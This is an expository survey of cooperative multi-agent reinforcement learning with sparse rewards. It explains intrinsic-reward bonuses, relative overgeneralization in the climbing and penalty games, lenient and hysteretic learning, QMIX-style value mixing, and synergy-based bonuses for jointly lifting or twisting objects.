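# Coordination Among Reinforcement-Learning Agents Under Sparse Rewards, and What Intrinsic Rewards Can Supply

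## Shared rewards, sparse rewards and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same procedure to a team that shares one reward, such as warehouse robots, the units on one side of a video game, or the two arms of a single machine. Many of these tasks give no reward until several members do the right thing together, which a team that starts out acting at random may never do. A common remedy is to add a second reward, which the learning system computes for itself, for things such as novelty or surprise. Researchers call this the *intrinsic reward*, or bonus, and call the reward from the task the *extrinsic reward*.

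### Two robots and a bar

Suppose two robots must lift a heavy bar, one at each end. Neither is strong enough alone, so this is a *synergistic task*, one whose goal the agents can reach only by acting together. Each robot is an *agent*, a learner that observes and acts. At every time step, each agent picks one action from its list (step left, close the gripper, pull up), and the two choices together form the *joint action*. If each robot has ten actions, there are 100 joint actions. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far, usually by assigning a probability to each action.

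Both robots receive the same reward, which is 1 at the moment the bar comes up level and 0 at every other moment. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a *sparse reward*. The learner tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A *value function* estimates that return in advance. V(s) is the expected return from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. Once the bar has gone up a few times, the situation "both grippers closed, bar still on the floor" acquires a high value although it gives no reward itself, and the steps that lead to it gain value in turn. Before the first lift, there is no reward to pass back, so learning has given no action a higher estimate than any other.

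The standard formal description is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Leaving out the time limit, Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by the tuple

$$\langle I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ R,\ \{O_i\},\ O,\ \gamma \rangle .$$

I is the set of agents. S is the set of states, here the positions of the robots and the bar. A_i is the list of actions open to agent i. T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** takes the world from state s to state s′, and R(s, **a**) is the single reward that the whole team receives. O_i is the set of observations agent i can have, such as images from its own camera, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. No robot sees the full state, so each one bases its choices on h_i, the history of its own observations and actions. The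 team looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

The product sign means that each robot draws its action separately, so the two can pull together only if training has taught them to act at the same moment or if both observe something that marks it. This restriction also makes the problem harder. Solving a finite, fully observed decision problem optimally takes time polynomial in its size, while the decentralized, partially observed version is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential.

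Most current methods soften this with *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, the learning algorithm may use all the information in the simulator, including the exact tilt of the bar and what both cameras see. Once training ends, each robot acts on its own history alone. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the idea, and counts as centralized training anything that uses information the agents will lack when they act. Bonuses fit easily into this scheme. They exist only during training, so they may depend on the combined observations of all the agents, which no single agent will have later.

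### Why chance fails

If one action in ten is right at each of three consecutive steps, an untrained agent choosing at random gets all three right about once in 1,000 tries. Two agents who must both be right at every step succeed about once in a million tries, and three succeed about once in a billion. In a simulator that runs 1,000 tries a second, the average wait for a first success is about one second for one agent, 17 minutes for two, eleven and a half days for three and almost 32 years for four.

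Real tasks are often easier than this because more than one sequence works. If two of the ten actions would do at each step, the pair's odds improve to one in 15,625. But real tasks are also often much longer than three steps, and the exponent grows with the length of the task and the number of agents.

Trying every joint action is not a practical solution either. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) proves that n agents with L actions each, choosing without coordination, need more than nLⁿ ln L steps on average to try every joint action once. With ten actions each, the exact averages are about 29 steps for one agent, 519 for two and 7,485 for three, and these figures cover only a single decision in a single situation.

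*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) calls a task tightly coupled when the reward stays at zero until a minimum number of agents coordinate. If two robots must lift an object together, a robot that does its half perfectly while its partner fails gets the same zero reward as one that wanders off. Standard test environments are also designed to give no reward for partial success. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) released the Multi-Robot Warehouse as open source. In this environment, robots earn a reward only when they complete the delivery of a requested shelf.

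Coordinated attempts do far better than independent ones. *MESA* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which two agents each pick one of U actions. They earn the full payoff if both pick one particular action, a little less if neither does, and nothing if only one does. When the agents choose independently and uniformly, the number of steps before a simple learned value function ranks the best pair highest grows at least in proportion to the U² joint actions. When both always try the same action as each other, the number of steps stays constant however large U is. The proofs cover a quadratic value function, which is much simpler than a neural network, and the matching rule works only because its designers knew beforehand that the best pair was a matching one. In the bar task, the robots have no such information about the solution.

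### Adding a bonus

An intrinsic reward gives the learner something to go on while the extrinsic reward is still zero. Toquebiau, Bredeche and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual combination as

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}},$$

where β, the *intrinsic weight*, sets how much the bonus counts. The algorithm then maximizes the return of the sum as if it were an ordinary reward. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, still describe this weighted sum as the conventional approach, though they propose to replace it because it can distort the task's own signal.

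What r_int measures is up to the designer. Three measures recur, all of them first developed for single agents.

**Visit counts.** The learner counts its visits to each state, n(s), and adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks as the count grows, such as 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). With the square-root version scaled by β = 0.1, the first visit to a state adds 0.1 and the hundredth adds 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for lifting the bar. Counting works poorly when states are camera images or joint angles, because exactly the same state almost never recurs. One fix is the pseudo-count, which uses a model of how densely past experience covers a region, so visits to similar states also count.

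**Forward-model error.** A *forward model* is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The bonus is the size of its mistake:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

The bonus is small where the learner has enough experience for the model to predict well, and large where the model mispredicts a new kind of contact or motion. Pure noise is also unpredictable, so it can attract an agent indefinitely.

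**Random network distillation.** In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced predicting the future with predicting a fixed function of the state. The function is a neural network φ with frozen random weights, and they train a second network φ′ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the difference between the two outputs, ‖φ(s) − φ′(s)‖. The output of φ is meaningless in itself, but it works as a target because it depends only on the state, so randomness in the environment doesn't change the answer for a given state, and because networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. To check that errors shrink on familiar inputs, Burda and colleagues trained φ′ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying share of one other digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell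 as the share rose.

Their main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game score, found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and their best agent trained on both often found 22. Toquebiau and colleagues built their 2024 bonus for teams partly on the measure behind this bonus.

An intrinsic reward reinforces whatever its formula measures, which may differ from what its designer intended. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four of them in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with sparse rewards: state counts, forward-model error, a reward for acting unpredictably, and a reward for learning skills that an observer could tell apart. The skill reward did not promote exploration. An agent can behave in distinguishable ways without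 covering much of the grid.

### The algorithms underneath

Researchers usually add a bonus to an existing multi-agent learning algorithm, the *backbone*. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) includes a table of methods with different backbones. EMC (a curiosity bonus) and CDS (a bonus for diversity among agents) use QPLEX, MASER (which generates subgoals) uses QMIX, and EOI (which rewards individuality) uses MAA2C. Each method's results therefore reflect the combination of bonus and backbone, not the bonus alone.

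QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent its own action values and feeds them into a mixing network that outputs one value for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so a rise in one agent's value cannot lower the team's, and each agent can choose the action with its highest value. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same step, such as lifting a bar.

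**QPLEX** (2020) splits each agent's values into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action relative to the best one. It lets the weights on the advantages depend on the joint action. In principle, it can represent every team value function whose best joint action consists of the agents' individual best actions. According to Amato, common implementations, which use the state where the theory calls for the joint history, cannot represent all of these functions under partial observation.

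*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes **MAPPO**, which trains a policy directly. Each agent has an *actor*, the network that chooses actions, and training adds a *critic*, a value network that may receive global information. MAPPO limits how much each update can change the policy, so it can reuse each batch of experience several times. Yu and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed the leading value-based methods on most tasks in four test suites.

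**MAA2C** has the same layout as MAPPO but a simpler update, and it uses each batch once. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) gives the signal that trains each actor as r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the reward has always been zero and the critic has learned to predict zero, this signal is also zero, and only an entropy term is left, which keeps the actor's choices random.

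### Reaching, valuing and repeating

A team that reliably lifts the bar has done three separate things. It has *reached* the coordinated outcome at least a few times, *valued* it correctly, so that the joint action that produced it ranks above the alternatives, and learned to *repeat* it on purpose. The chance calculation covers only the first of these.

Rashid and colleagues ran an experiment that separates learning the value of joint actions from finding the rewards. In their two-step game, one agent's first action leads either to a branch where the reward is always 7, or to a branch where it is 8 if both agents pick action B and at most 1 otherwise. The agents acted at random throughout the 5,000 training episodes, so they saw every outcome many times. QMIX learned to prefer the branch with the 8. Its predecessor VDN, which only adds the agents' values together, estimated the 8 at 6.51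 and so preferred the safe branch, even though it had enough experience to learn the better choice.

QMIX fails on a harsher game, in which the team's reward is 8 for one joint action, −12 for a lone deviation from it, and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that QMIX values the best joint action at −7.76. This is a case of relative overgeneralization, in which agents favour actions that do tolerably with any partner. *QPLEX* reports a correct 8.0 for the same payoffs, so the error comes partly from QMIX's form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace another part to sampling. The training loss weights each joint action by how often exploration produces it, so finding a success twice among thousands of failures hardly changes its estimated value.

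Repeating a success requires both policies to shift, and reliable success is hard for the same reason the first success was rare, which is that both agents must act correctly at every step. Two robots that each pick the right action nine times in ten complete a three-step lift only 53 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A novelty bonus helps little because it shrinks with familiarity. When Burda and colleagues ran their agent on the bonus alone, it scored best when it interacted with certain objects in the game, but it had no incentive to continue once those interactions became repetitive, and its scores were not consistently high. By the hundredth lift, a count-based bonus is a tenth of what it was for the first. The incentive to keep lifting has to come from the extrinsic reward, through values that the backbone has learned correctly.

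## Why agents avoid a coordinated action they have already tried

A team can try its best joint action many times and still learn to avoid it. Each agent rates its own actions by the rewards that followed them, so it can rate an action that earns a high reward only with a matching partner below one whose best reward is lower. This is called relative overgeneralization, and the standard example is a game with a single move.

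### The climbing game

Two agents each pick A, B or C at the same moment, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet. The payoffs come from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
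| Agent 1 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both pick A. Suppose that each agent keeps one value for each of its own actions, and that its partner, still untrained, chooses uniformly. Agent 1's value for A then settles at (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. The other averages work the same way:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

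A looks worst to agent 1 and second worst to agent 2. Both favour C, although they earn only 5 when both pick it. A modest increase in how often the partner picks A doesn't change this. If the partner picks A with probability p and splits the rest evenly between B and C, A earns 26p − 15 on average, which exceeds C's average only when p is above 0.61 for agent 1 and 0.65 for agent 2.

Claus and Boutilier had learners play this game repeatedly, choosing almost at random at first and more greedily over time. The pair settled on C and C first. With its partner on C, one agent earns 6 from B instead of 5, so it switches to B. The other then earns 7 from B instead of 6, so it switches too. They stay there because neither agent can gain by changing alone. If each now explores on one step in ten by picking uniformly, an agent that tries A meets a partner on B 28 times out of 30, and its average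 for A drops to −27.6. Claus and Boutilier argue that such learners almost surely reach some equilibrium if exploration decreases in the right way, but not necessarily the best one.

Their second example, the penalty game, pays 10 if both agents pick A or both pick C, 2 if both pick B, a penalty k if one picks A and the other C, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who picks uniformly at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B, the safe action, has the higher average once k falls below −8. With k = −10 the gap is small, and ordinary learners reached a payoff of 10 in some runs and 2 in others. With k = −100 they settled on B almost every time.

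The robots with the bar avoid this trap as long as a failed lift carries no penalty. Suppose a successful lift earns 1 and the partner picks at random among ten actions, only one of which is right. Pulling at the decisive moment then averages 0.1, and every other action averages 0. With a penalty of 0.2 for pulling alone, pulling averages −0.08, which is worse than standing still.

### Equal visits, same averages

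Agents can avoid the best joint action even after trying it many times. If they visit all nine cells 100 times each, agent 1 has 300 results for A, which add up to 1,100 − 3,000 + 0 = −1,900 and average −6.33. After 10,000 visits to each cell, the average is still −6.33, and the agent is only more certain of it. A novelty bonus that evens out the visits therefore doesn't help this kind of learner. The rel_overgen experiments test whether a bonus for new joint situations can do better. Exploration does help if the agents' choices are correlated, because an agent that tries A mostly when its partner tries A sees an average close to 11.

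Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe both agents' actions and keep a separate value for each of the nine pairs of actions. These agents learn that A with A gives a reward of 11. But when choosing an action, each agent weights the values by how often its partner has picked each action so far, so its estimate for each of its own actions is again an average over the partner's past choices. They did little better than agents that ignored their partners.

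### Discounting bad outcomes

The crudest remedy is to rate each action by the best result it has ever produced. In the climbing game, this gives A a value of 11, B a value of 7 and C a value of 5 or 6, so both agents pick A. Distributed Q-learning (2000) does this by raising an action's value when it produces a better result and never lowering it. Each agent also keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher value, which lets the two agents in the penalty game settle on the same one of the two equally good outcomes.

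Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It lowers values too, but at a smaller learning rate than it raises them. How small the rate must be follows from a short calculation. Call the ratio of the two rates ρ. Against a uniform partner, A's value v stops moving when upward and downward corrections balance:

$$11 - v = \rho\,[(v+30) + v], \qquad v = \frac{11-30\rho}{1+2\rho}.$$

Repeating the calculation for the other actions shows that agent 1 prefers A when ρ is below 1/5, and agent 2 prefers it when ρ is below 1/7. For both agents to prefer A, results that are worse than expected must therefore count less than a seventh as much as results that are better than expected.

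Random rewards spoil this. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, compared several methods on the climbing game and on two noisy versions with the same expected payoffs. In the partly random version, B with B pays 14 or 0 with equal chance instead of a steady 7. In the fully random one, every cell pays one of two amounts. They tuned each method for each version and counted how many of 10,000 runs ended on A with A:

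| Method | Fixed payoffs | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning (averages) | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning (best result) | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning (two rates) | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

A learner that remembers only the best result soon sees the 14 and prefers B, although B with B is worth only 7 on average. A learner with two learning rates prefers A only if their ratio ρ falls in a narrow range. Under the same uniform-partner calculation, ρ must now also stay above about 0.07, or the occasional 14 makes B look better than A. Wei and Luke's tuned ratio for this version, 0.1, is within that range. In the fully random game, no ratio makes agent 1 prefer A.

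In lenient learning, each action has a temperature that starts high and falls whenever the agent takes that action. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most results that would lower the action's value. As it falls, the agent accepts more of them, until it simply averages its results. With Wei and Luke's default settings, the agent accepts a bad result about 2 per cent of the time at first and about 95 per cent of the time after it has taken the action 1,000 times. Ignoring bad results early protects A's value while the partner is still choosing at random. Averaging later corrects for lucky draws, by which time the partner should have settled on A as well.

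The timing of leniency has to suit the game. Wei and Luke set one leniency parameter at ten million for the fixed payoffs and at 10 for the fully random ones. If the agents are still exploring when leniency runs out, they can lose a good solution they had already found. In one run on the fully random game, both agents favored action A at about step 2,000 but were abandoning it for C by step 2,500. Wei and Luke reduced such losses by switching each agent to purely greedy choice once its temperature fell below a threshold. Both agents must also be lenient. A lenient learner paired with an ordinary Q-learner found the best outcome in only 27 of 10,000 runs, even with fixed payoffs.

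### Telling a partner's mistake from bad luck

An agent that observes only its own action and the reward cannot tell whether a low payoff came from its partner or from chance. Some methods give the agent extra information to help it distinguish the two.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) presents a method in which agents discard whole episodes that look like coordination failures. For each high-level choice, an agent estimates the range of rewards that coordinated play produces, and it learns only from episodes whose reward is above the bottom of that range. The paper tests the method on a climbing game set in a grid world, where two firefighters each pick up an explosive, an extinguisher or a blanket before meeting at a fire. In the layout where neither could see the other's pick, lenient agents struggled once every payoff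 was random. Agents using the intervals mostly learned to pick the explosive together, though a couple of the 30 runs faltered.

The method requires knowing which high-level choice each episode belongs to, and Palmer and colleagues identify this from the equipment. It also requires the lowest reward for coordinated play to be higher than the reward for failed coordination. The bar task would violate this condition if well-timed lifts sometimes slipped, because a slip and a lone attempt would both give a reward of 0.

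Lenient learning had a different problem in the same game. It keeps a temperature for each observation-action pair, and Palmer and colleagues estimated that there were more than 16 million such pairs. With slow cooling, the agents had not converged after 10,000 episodes, but with fast cooling, they stopped being lenient while they were still failing to coordinate.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes MaxMax Q-learning, in which each agent learns to predict a range of next states, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, given the current state and its own action. Much of the spread comes from what the partner might do. The agent draws 15 possible next states from the range, adds the one that occurred, scores each by predicted reward plus later value, and learns from the highest-scoring one.

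In one test, two agents had to enter a zone around a target together, and entering alone brought a penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, MaxMax Q-learning scored −15.7 on average and a hysteretic learner scored −19.1. With a penalty of 0.5, MaxMax Q-learning scored −18.0 and the hysteretic learner scored −50.1.

The theory assumes a deterministic environment, in which only the partner's choice can change the outcome. If chance also affects the next state, the maximum picks out lucky outcomes as well as cooperative ones. Zhu and colleagues added moderate random noise to the positions or the rewards in one game, and their method still performed best, but this symmetric noise was a milder test than a random payoff of 14 or 0. The method also gets information about the partner only from the next state, so it would have no next states to choose between in the original climbing game, which ends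 with the payoff.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism of this kind a single formula. The value of a situation is the most the team could earn by departing from its present policy π, less a charge for how far it departs:

$$V(s) = \max_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf a}\hat\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,Q(s,\mathbf a) - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,e^{\kappa Q(s,\mathbf a)}.$$

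KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. As κ approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average over the agents' actions, and as κ grows, it approaches the maximum. The optimism applies only to the agents' choices, not to random next states, because Q already averages over those states. This separation requires values for joint actions. To derive a rule that each agent can learn from samples, Zhang, Li and colleagues have to assume that a joint action always leads to the same next state.

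### Why QMIX cannot represent these payoffs

In centralized training, the learning algorithm sees every agent's action, so not knowing the partner's action can no longer explain the failure to coordinate. QMIX still fails here because its team value f(Q₁, Q₂) can never fall when either agent's own value rises. In the climbing game, if agent 2 picks A, agent 1 should prefer A to B (11 against −30), so Q₁(A) must be higher than Q₁(B). If agent 2 picks B, agent 1 should prefer B to A (7 against −30), so Q₁(B) must be higher than Q₁(A). Q₁ cannot satisfy both conditions, however large the network or long the training.

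In the harsher game mentioned earlier, the reward is 8 if both agents take the risky action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A monotonic mixer can rank the risky action lowest for both agents. It then cannot assign a higher value to both agents taking the action than to one taking it alone, so the best fit sets those five cells to their average, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8. QMIX learned values close to this, with −7.76 for all five cells and about 0 for the rest. The mixer can also rank the risky action highest, in which case the best fit is 8 for both agents taking it and −6, the average of the other eight cells, for everything else.

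With all nine cells weighted equally, the second compromise has a smaller squared error than the first (288 against 320), but QMIX still converged to the first. A likely reason is that the risky action has a lower average payoff from the start (−5.3, against −4 for each safe action), and once the agents prefer the safe actions, most of the payoffs they record are zero.

Optimistic exploration pushes training towards the second compromise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give each agent an extra network that mostly ignores downward corrections, and use it only to pick exploratory actions. The main value estimates are trained in the usual way, on data in which the risky joint action appears more often. With this change, QMIX estimated the value of that joint action at 7.8 and every other cell between −6.1 and −6.4. The estimates for cells whose true reward is zero are badly wrong, but the agents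 pick the right action.

The extra network takes the full state as input, so it needs centralized training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that its estimates converge to the highest return, which is the return from the luckiest outcome when rewards are random. In the partly random climbing game, the network would therefore steer exploration towards B.

### Values for pairs and whole teams

A value function with one entry for every joint action can represent any payoff table, but the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested several forms of value function on a climbing game with six agents and three actions each, which gives 729 joint actions. The team earns 6 if everyone picks the risky action, 0 if only some do and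 3 if nobody does. After 100,000 random samples, a single network with 729 outputs had not learned the game. A sum of one value per agent also failed. Only a sum of values for all 15 pairs of agents ranked the best joint action correctly. A sum over groups of three, which is more expressive, gave that joint action a large negative value.

The arithmetic helps explain this odd result. The payoff depends only on how many agents take the risk, and the best-fitting sum over pairs is a quadratic in that number. The quadratic has to drop from 3 and stay low over the common middle cases, which makes it rise again at the far end. An exact least-squares fit gives the best joint action a value of about 3.2, the highest of any. With groups of three, the curve is a cubic. It fits the common cases better but falls to about −0.7 at the best joint action, which makes up only one sample in 729. The pairs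 succeed partly because the quadratic happens to rise at the far end, so they may not succeed with other payoffs.

Deep coordination graphs use pairwise values in tasks with many steps. The designer has to choose which pairs to include, and in Castellini and colleagues' game a random division into pairs was not enough. The agents must then search for the joint action with the highest total, usually by passing messages between neighbours, which conflicts with having each agent act only on its own observations.

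Agents that learn a joint value function must also agree on which joint action to take. Claus and Boutilier tested such agents in the penalty game with k = −10. Agents that assumed their partner would choose the best matching action did poorly, because one could aim for A while the other aimed for C. When they weighted this assumption by the partner's past behaviour, they reached a payoff of 10 every time.

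### When the reward depends on positions

The restriction on QMIX applies to actions taken at the same step in the same state. Its mixing network also receives the full state during training, and the team's value can vary with the state in any way. Many coordinated tasks reward agents for where they are, so QMIX can represent these tasks more easily than a payoff table.

Suppose the agents receive the same rewards at every step: 8 if both are inside a zone, −12 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Agent 1 gains by entering if agent 2 is already inside, but loses if agent 2 is outside and stays there. These are two different states, so the mixer can give them different values without conflict.

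Even the step where both agents stand outside can become easier. Suppose five steps remain after it, and the agents have already learned that a partner inside is worth joining. The total reward is 48 if they enter together, 28 if one enters alone and the other joins at the next step, and 0 if neither ever enters. These values rise with each agent that enters, as a monotonic mixer requires. If only one step is left, the original conflict returns.

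Each agent still has to act on its own observations. If agent 2 cannot see that agent 1 has gone in, its value for entering again averages over cases where agent 1 is there and cases where it is not. The firefighting agents in Palmer and colleagues' experiments trained independently, without a mixer, but they show the effect of seeing a partner's choice. Mildly optimistic hysteretic learners settled on the best pair of choices many times under each kind of reward when they could watch each other choose equipment, but only twice when the choice was hidden. More forgiving learners benefited less consistently, and in a few settings more of their runs succeeded when the choice was hidden.

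## Rewarding effects that no agent would produce alone

Optimistic updates and richer value functions help agents that have already tried the coordinated action, but agents that have never lifted the bar need a signal that leads them to lift it. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a signal for synergistic tasks, rewarding the agents when their joint action has an effect that they would not have produced by acting one after the other.

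The paper's example is opening a bottle. If one hand holds the base while the other twists the cap, only the cap turns. If the first hand holds the base but lets go before the second twists, the whole bottle turns. The actions are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from whether they happen at the same time, and the bonus measures that difference.

### Composing two single-agent predictions

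The simulator shows only what happened when both agents acted, so the method needs forward models to estimate the effect each would have had alone. Chitnis and colleagues first split the state into three parts, s = ⟨s_A, s_B, s_env⟩. s_A and s_B describe the agents' own bodies, such as joint positions, joint velocities and gripper pose, while s_env holds everything else, mainly the object's position, orientation and shape. They also split the joint action into a_A and a_B.

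Before any joint training, agent A acts at random for 100,000 samples while agent B does nothing. A small neural network, f_A, learns from these samples to predict the next s_env from the current s_env, s_A and a_A. The agents then swap roles to train f_B. This stage uses no task reward, and both models stay fixed afterwards.

The composed prediction feeds the output of one model into the other:

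$$f_{\text{comp}}(s,\mathbf a) = f_B\big(f_A(s_{\text{env}}, s_A, a_A),\; s_B,\; a_B\big).$$

The model f_A predicts where the object would be after A's action, and f_B starts from that position and adds the effect of B's action. Because f_B receives no information about A's body, it cannot account for A's grip. Suppose A holds the base of the bottle and B twists the cap by 90 degrees. f_A predicts no change. f_B was trained only on bottles whose base was free to turn, so it predicts that base and cap turn together by 90 degrees. In reality only the cap turns, so the composed prediction is wrong by 90 degrees for the base.

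Likewise, no arm lifted the bar alone during pretraining, so the composed prediction is that the bar stays on the table or is only partly raised.

### Paying for the gap

The first bonus is the distance between the true next state of the environment and the composed prediction:

$$r_1^{\text{int}} = \lVert s'_{\text{env}} - f_{\text{comp}}(s,\mathbf a)\rVert .$$

Unlike the task reward, the bonus is graded. It is larger for a joint lift of 10 cm than for one of 5 cm, although the task reward is zero until the bar has risen 25 cm. The agents therefore get feedback on small improvements even in their first clumsy attempts.

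The bonus also does not fade with practice, because f_A and f_B are fixed. Unlike with a count-based bonus, the hundredth joint lift earns as much as the first. The agents therefore keep their incentive to repeat the lift, but the bonus also continues to compete with the task reward.

The bonus covers only one step at a time. When both arms close their grippers on the bar, the bar hardly moves and the composed prediction is about right, so the bonus is close to zero. The bonus comes at the next step, when both arms lift, and the learning algorithm has to pass its value back to the grasp. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the idea to whole sequences of actions.

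### A bonus that the learner can differentiate

The first bonus depends on the true outcome, so the agents have to take an action before they know how large the bonus will be. The simulator returns only the outcome, not how it would change if the action were slightly different, so the learner cannot compute the gradient of the bonus with respect to the action.

The second bonus replaces the true outcome with a prediction. A third network, f_joint, receives the complete state and both agents' actions, and predicts the next s_env:

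$$r_2^{\text{int}} = \lVert f_{\text{joint}}(s,\mathbf a) - f_{\text{comp}}(s,\mathbf a)\rVert .$$

Every part of this formula is a neural network, so the learner can differentiate the bonus with respect to **a**. The joint model starts untrained and learns alongside the policy from the same experience, so it needs no separate data and trains on the joint actions that the agents are exploring. Its early predictions are poor, which makes the early bonuses poor too. If f_joint matches the true outcome, the two bonuses are equal.

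Chitnis and colleagues use the slope in a policy-gradient method, which changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J(θ). Let r_full be the reward with the bonus included, and let τ̄_t be everything that happened up to and including the state s_t, but before the action a_t. A change in θ affects both the states the agents reach and the actions they choose there. The product rule separates these two effects:

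$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb E\big[r^{\text{full}}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\bar\tau_t)\big] + \mathbb E_{\bar\tau_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r_2^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t)\,]\big] \Big).$$

The left-hand term is close to what any policy-gradient algorithm computes. It makes earlier actions more likely if they led to states with high rewards, and it needs only the value of each reward. The right-hand term uses the slope of the bonus at the current step. It does not include the task reward, because in these tasks that reward depends on the state and not on the action just chosen.

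To compute the right-hand term, the policy must sample its action in a differentiable way. For a continuous action such as the height of a lift, it can output a mean μ and a spread σ and set a = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution. The gradient of the bonus with respect to a can then be backpropagated through μ and σ to the network's parameters. With this gradient, one sample is enough to estimate whether a slightly higher lift would widen the gap between the joint and the composed predictions, whereas an ordinary policy-gradient learner has to try several heights and compare their rewards.

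The gradient follows the predicted bonus, so an error in any of the three models can push the policy in the wrong direction. The noise trick also suits continuous settings better than discrete choices, such as whether to grasp or twist. Chitnis and colleagues use PPO, the single-agent method on which MAPPO builds, and add the right-hand term to its gradient without otherwise changing the algorithm. This counts the effect of each action on its own immediate bonus twice, but they report that it made little difference in preliminary experiments.

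### How this differs from ordinary surprise

Ordinary surprise is the joint model's prediction error, ‖f_joint(s, **a**) − s′_env‖. It rewards agents for any effect the joint model mispredicts, including effects that one agent produces alone. One arm knocking a ball across the table may produce as large an error as two arms lifting a bar.

The three quantities are closely related. By the triangle inequality, r₁ and r₂ can differ by at most the ordinary surprise. As the joint model improves, surprise shrinks towards zero and r₂ approaches r₁, which stays large for joint effects. The following comparison uses r₁:

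| Event | Ordinary surprise | Synergy bonus r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms lift the bar for the first time | High | High |
| Both arms lift the bar for the hundredth time | Lower, because the joint model has learned the effect | As high as the first time |
| One arm moves the ball in a way its own model predicts | High until the joint model learns it | Near zero |
| One arm moves the ball in a way its own model never learned | High until the joint model learns it | High, and stays high |

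The last row is a weakness: a mistake in a single-agent model looks like cooperation.

If the object jitters unpredictably, the first synergy bonus, r₁, rewards the jitter, because no model can match the true outcome. The second bonus should be much less sensitive to it. Its two models each predict a single typical outcome, so the difference between their predictions mostly leaves out the jitter.

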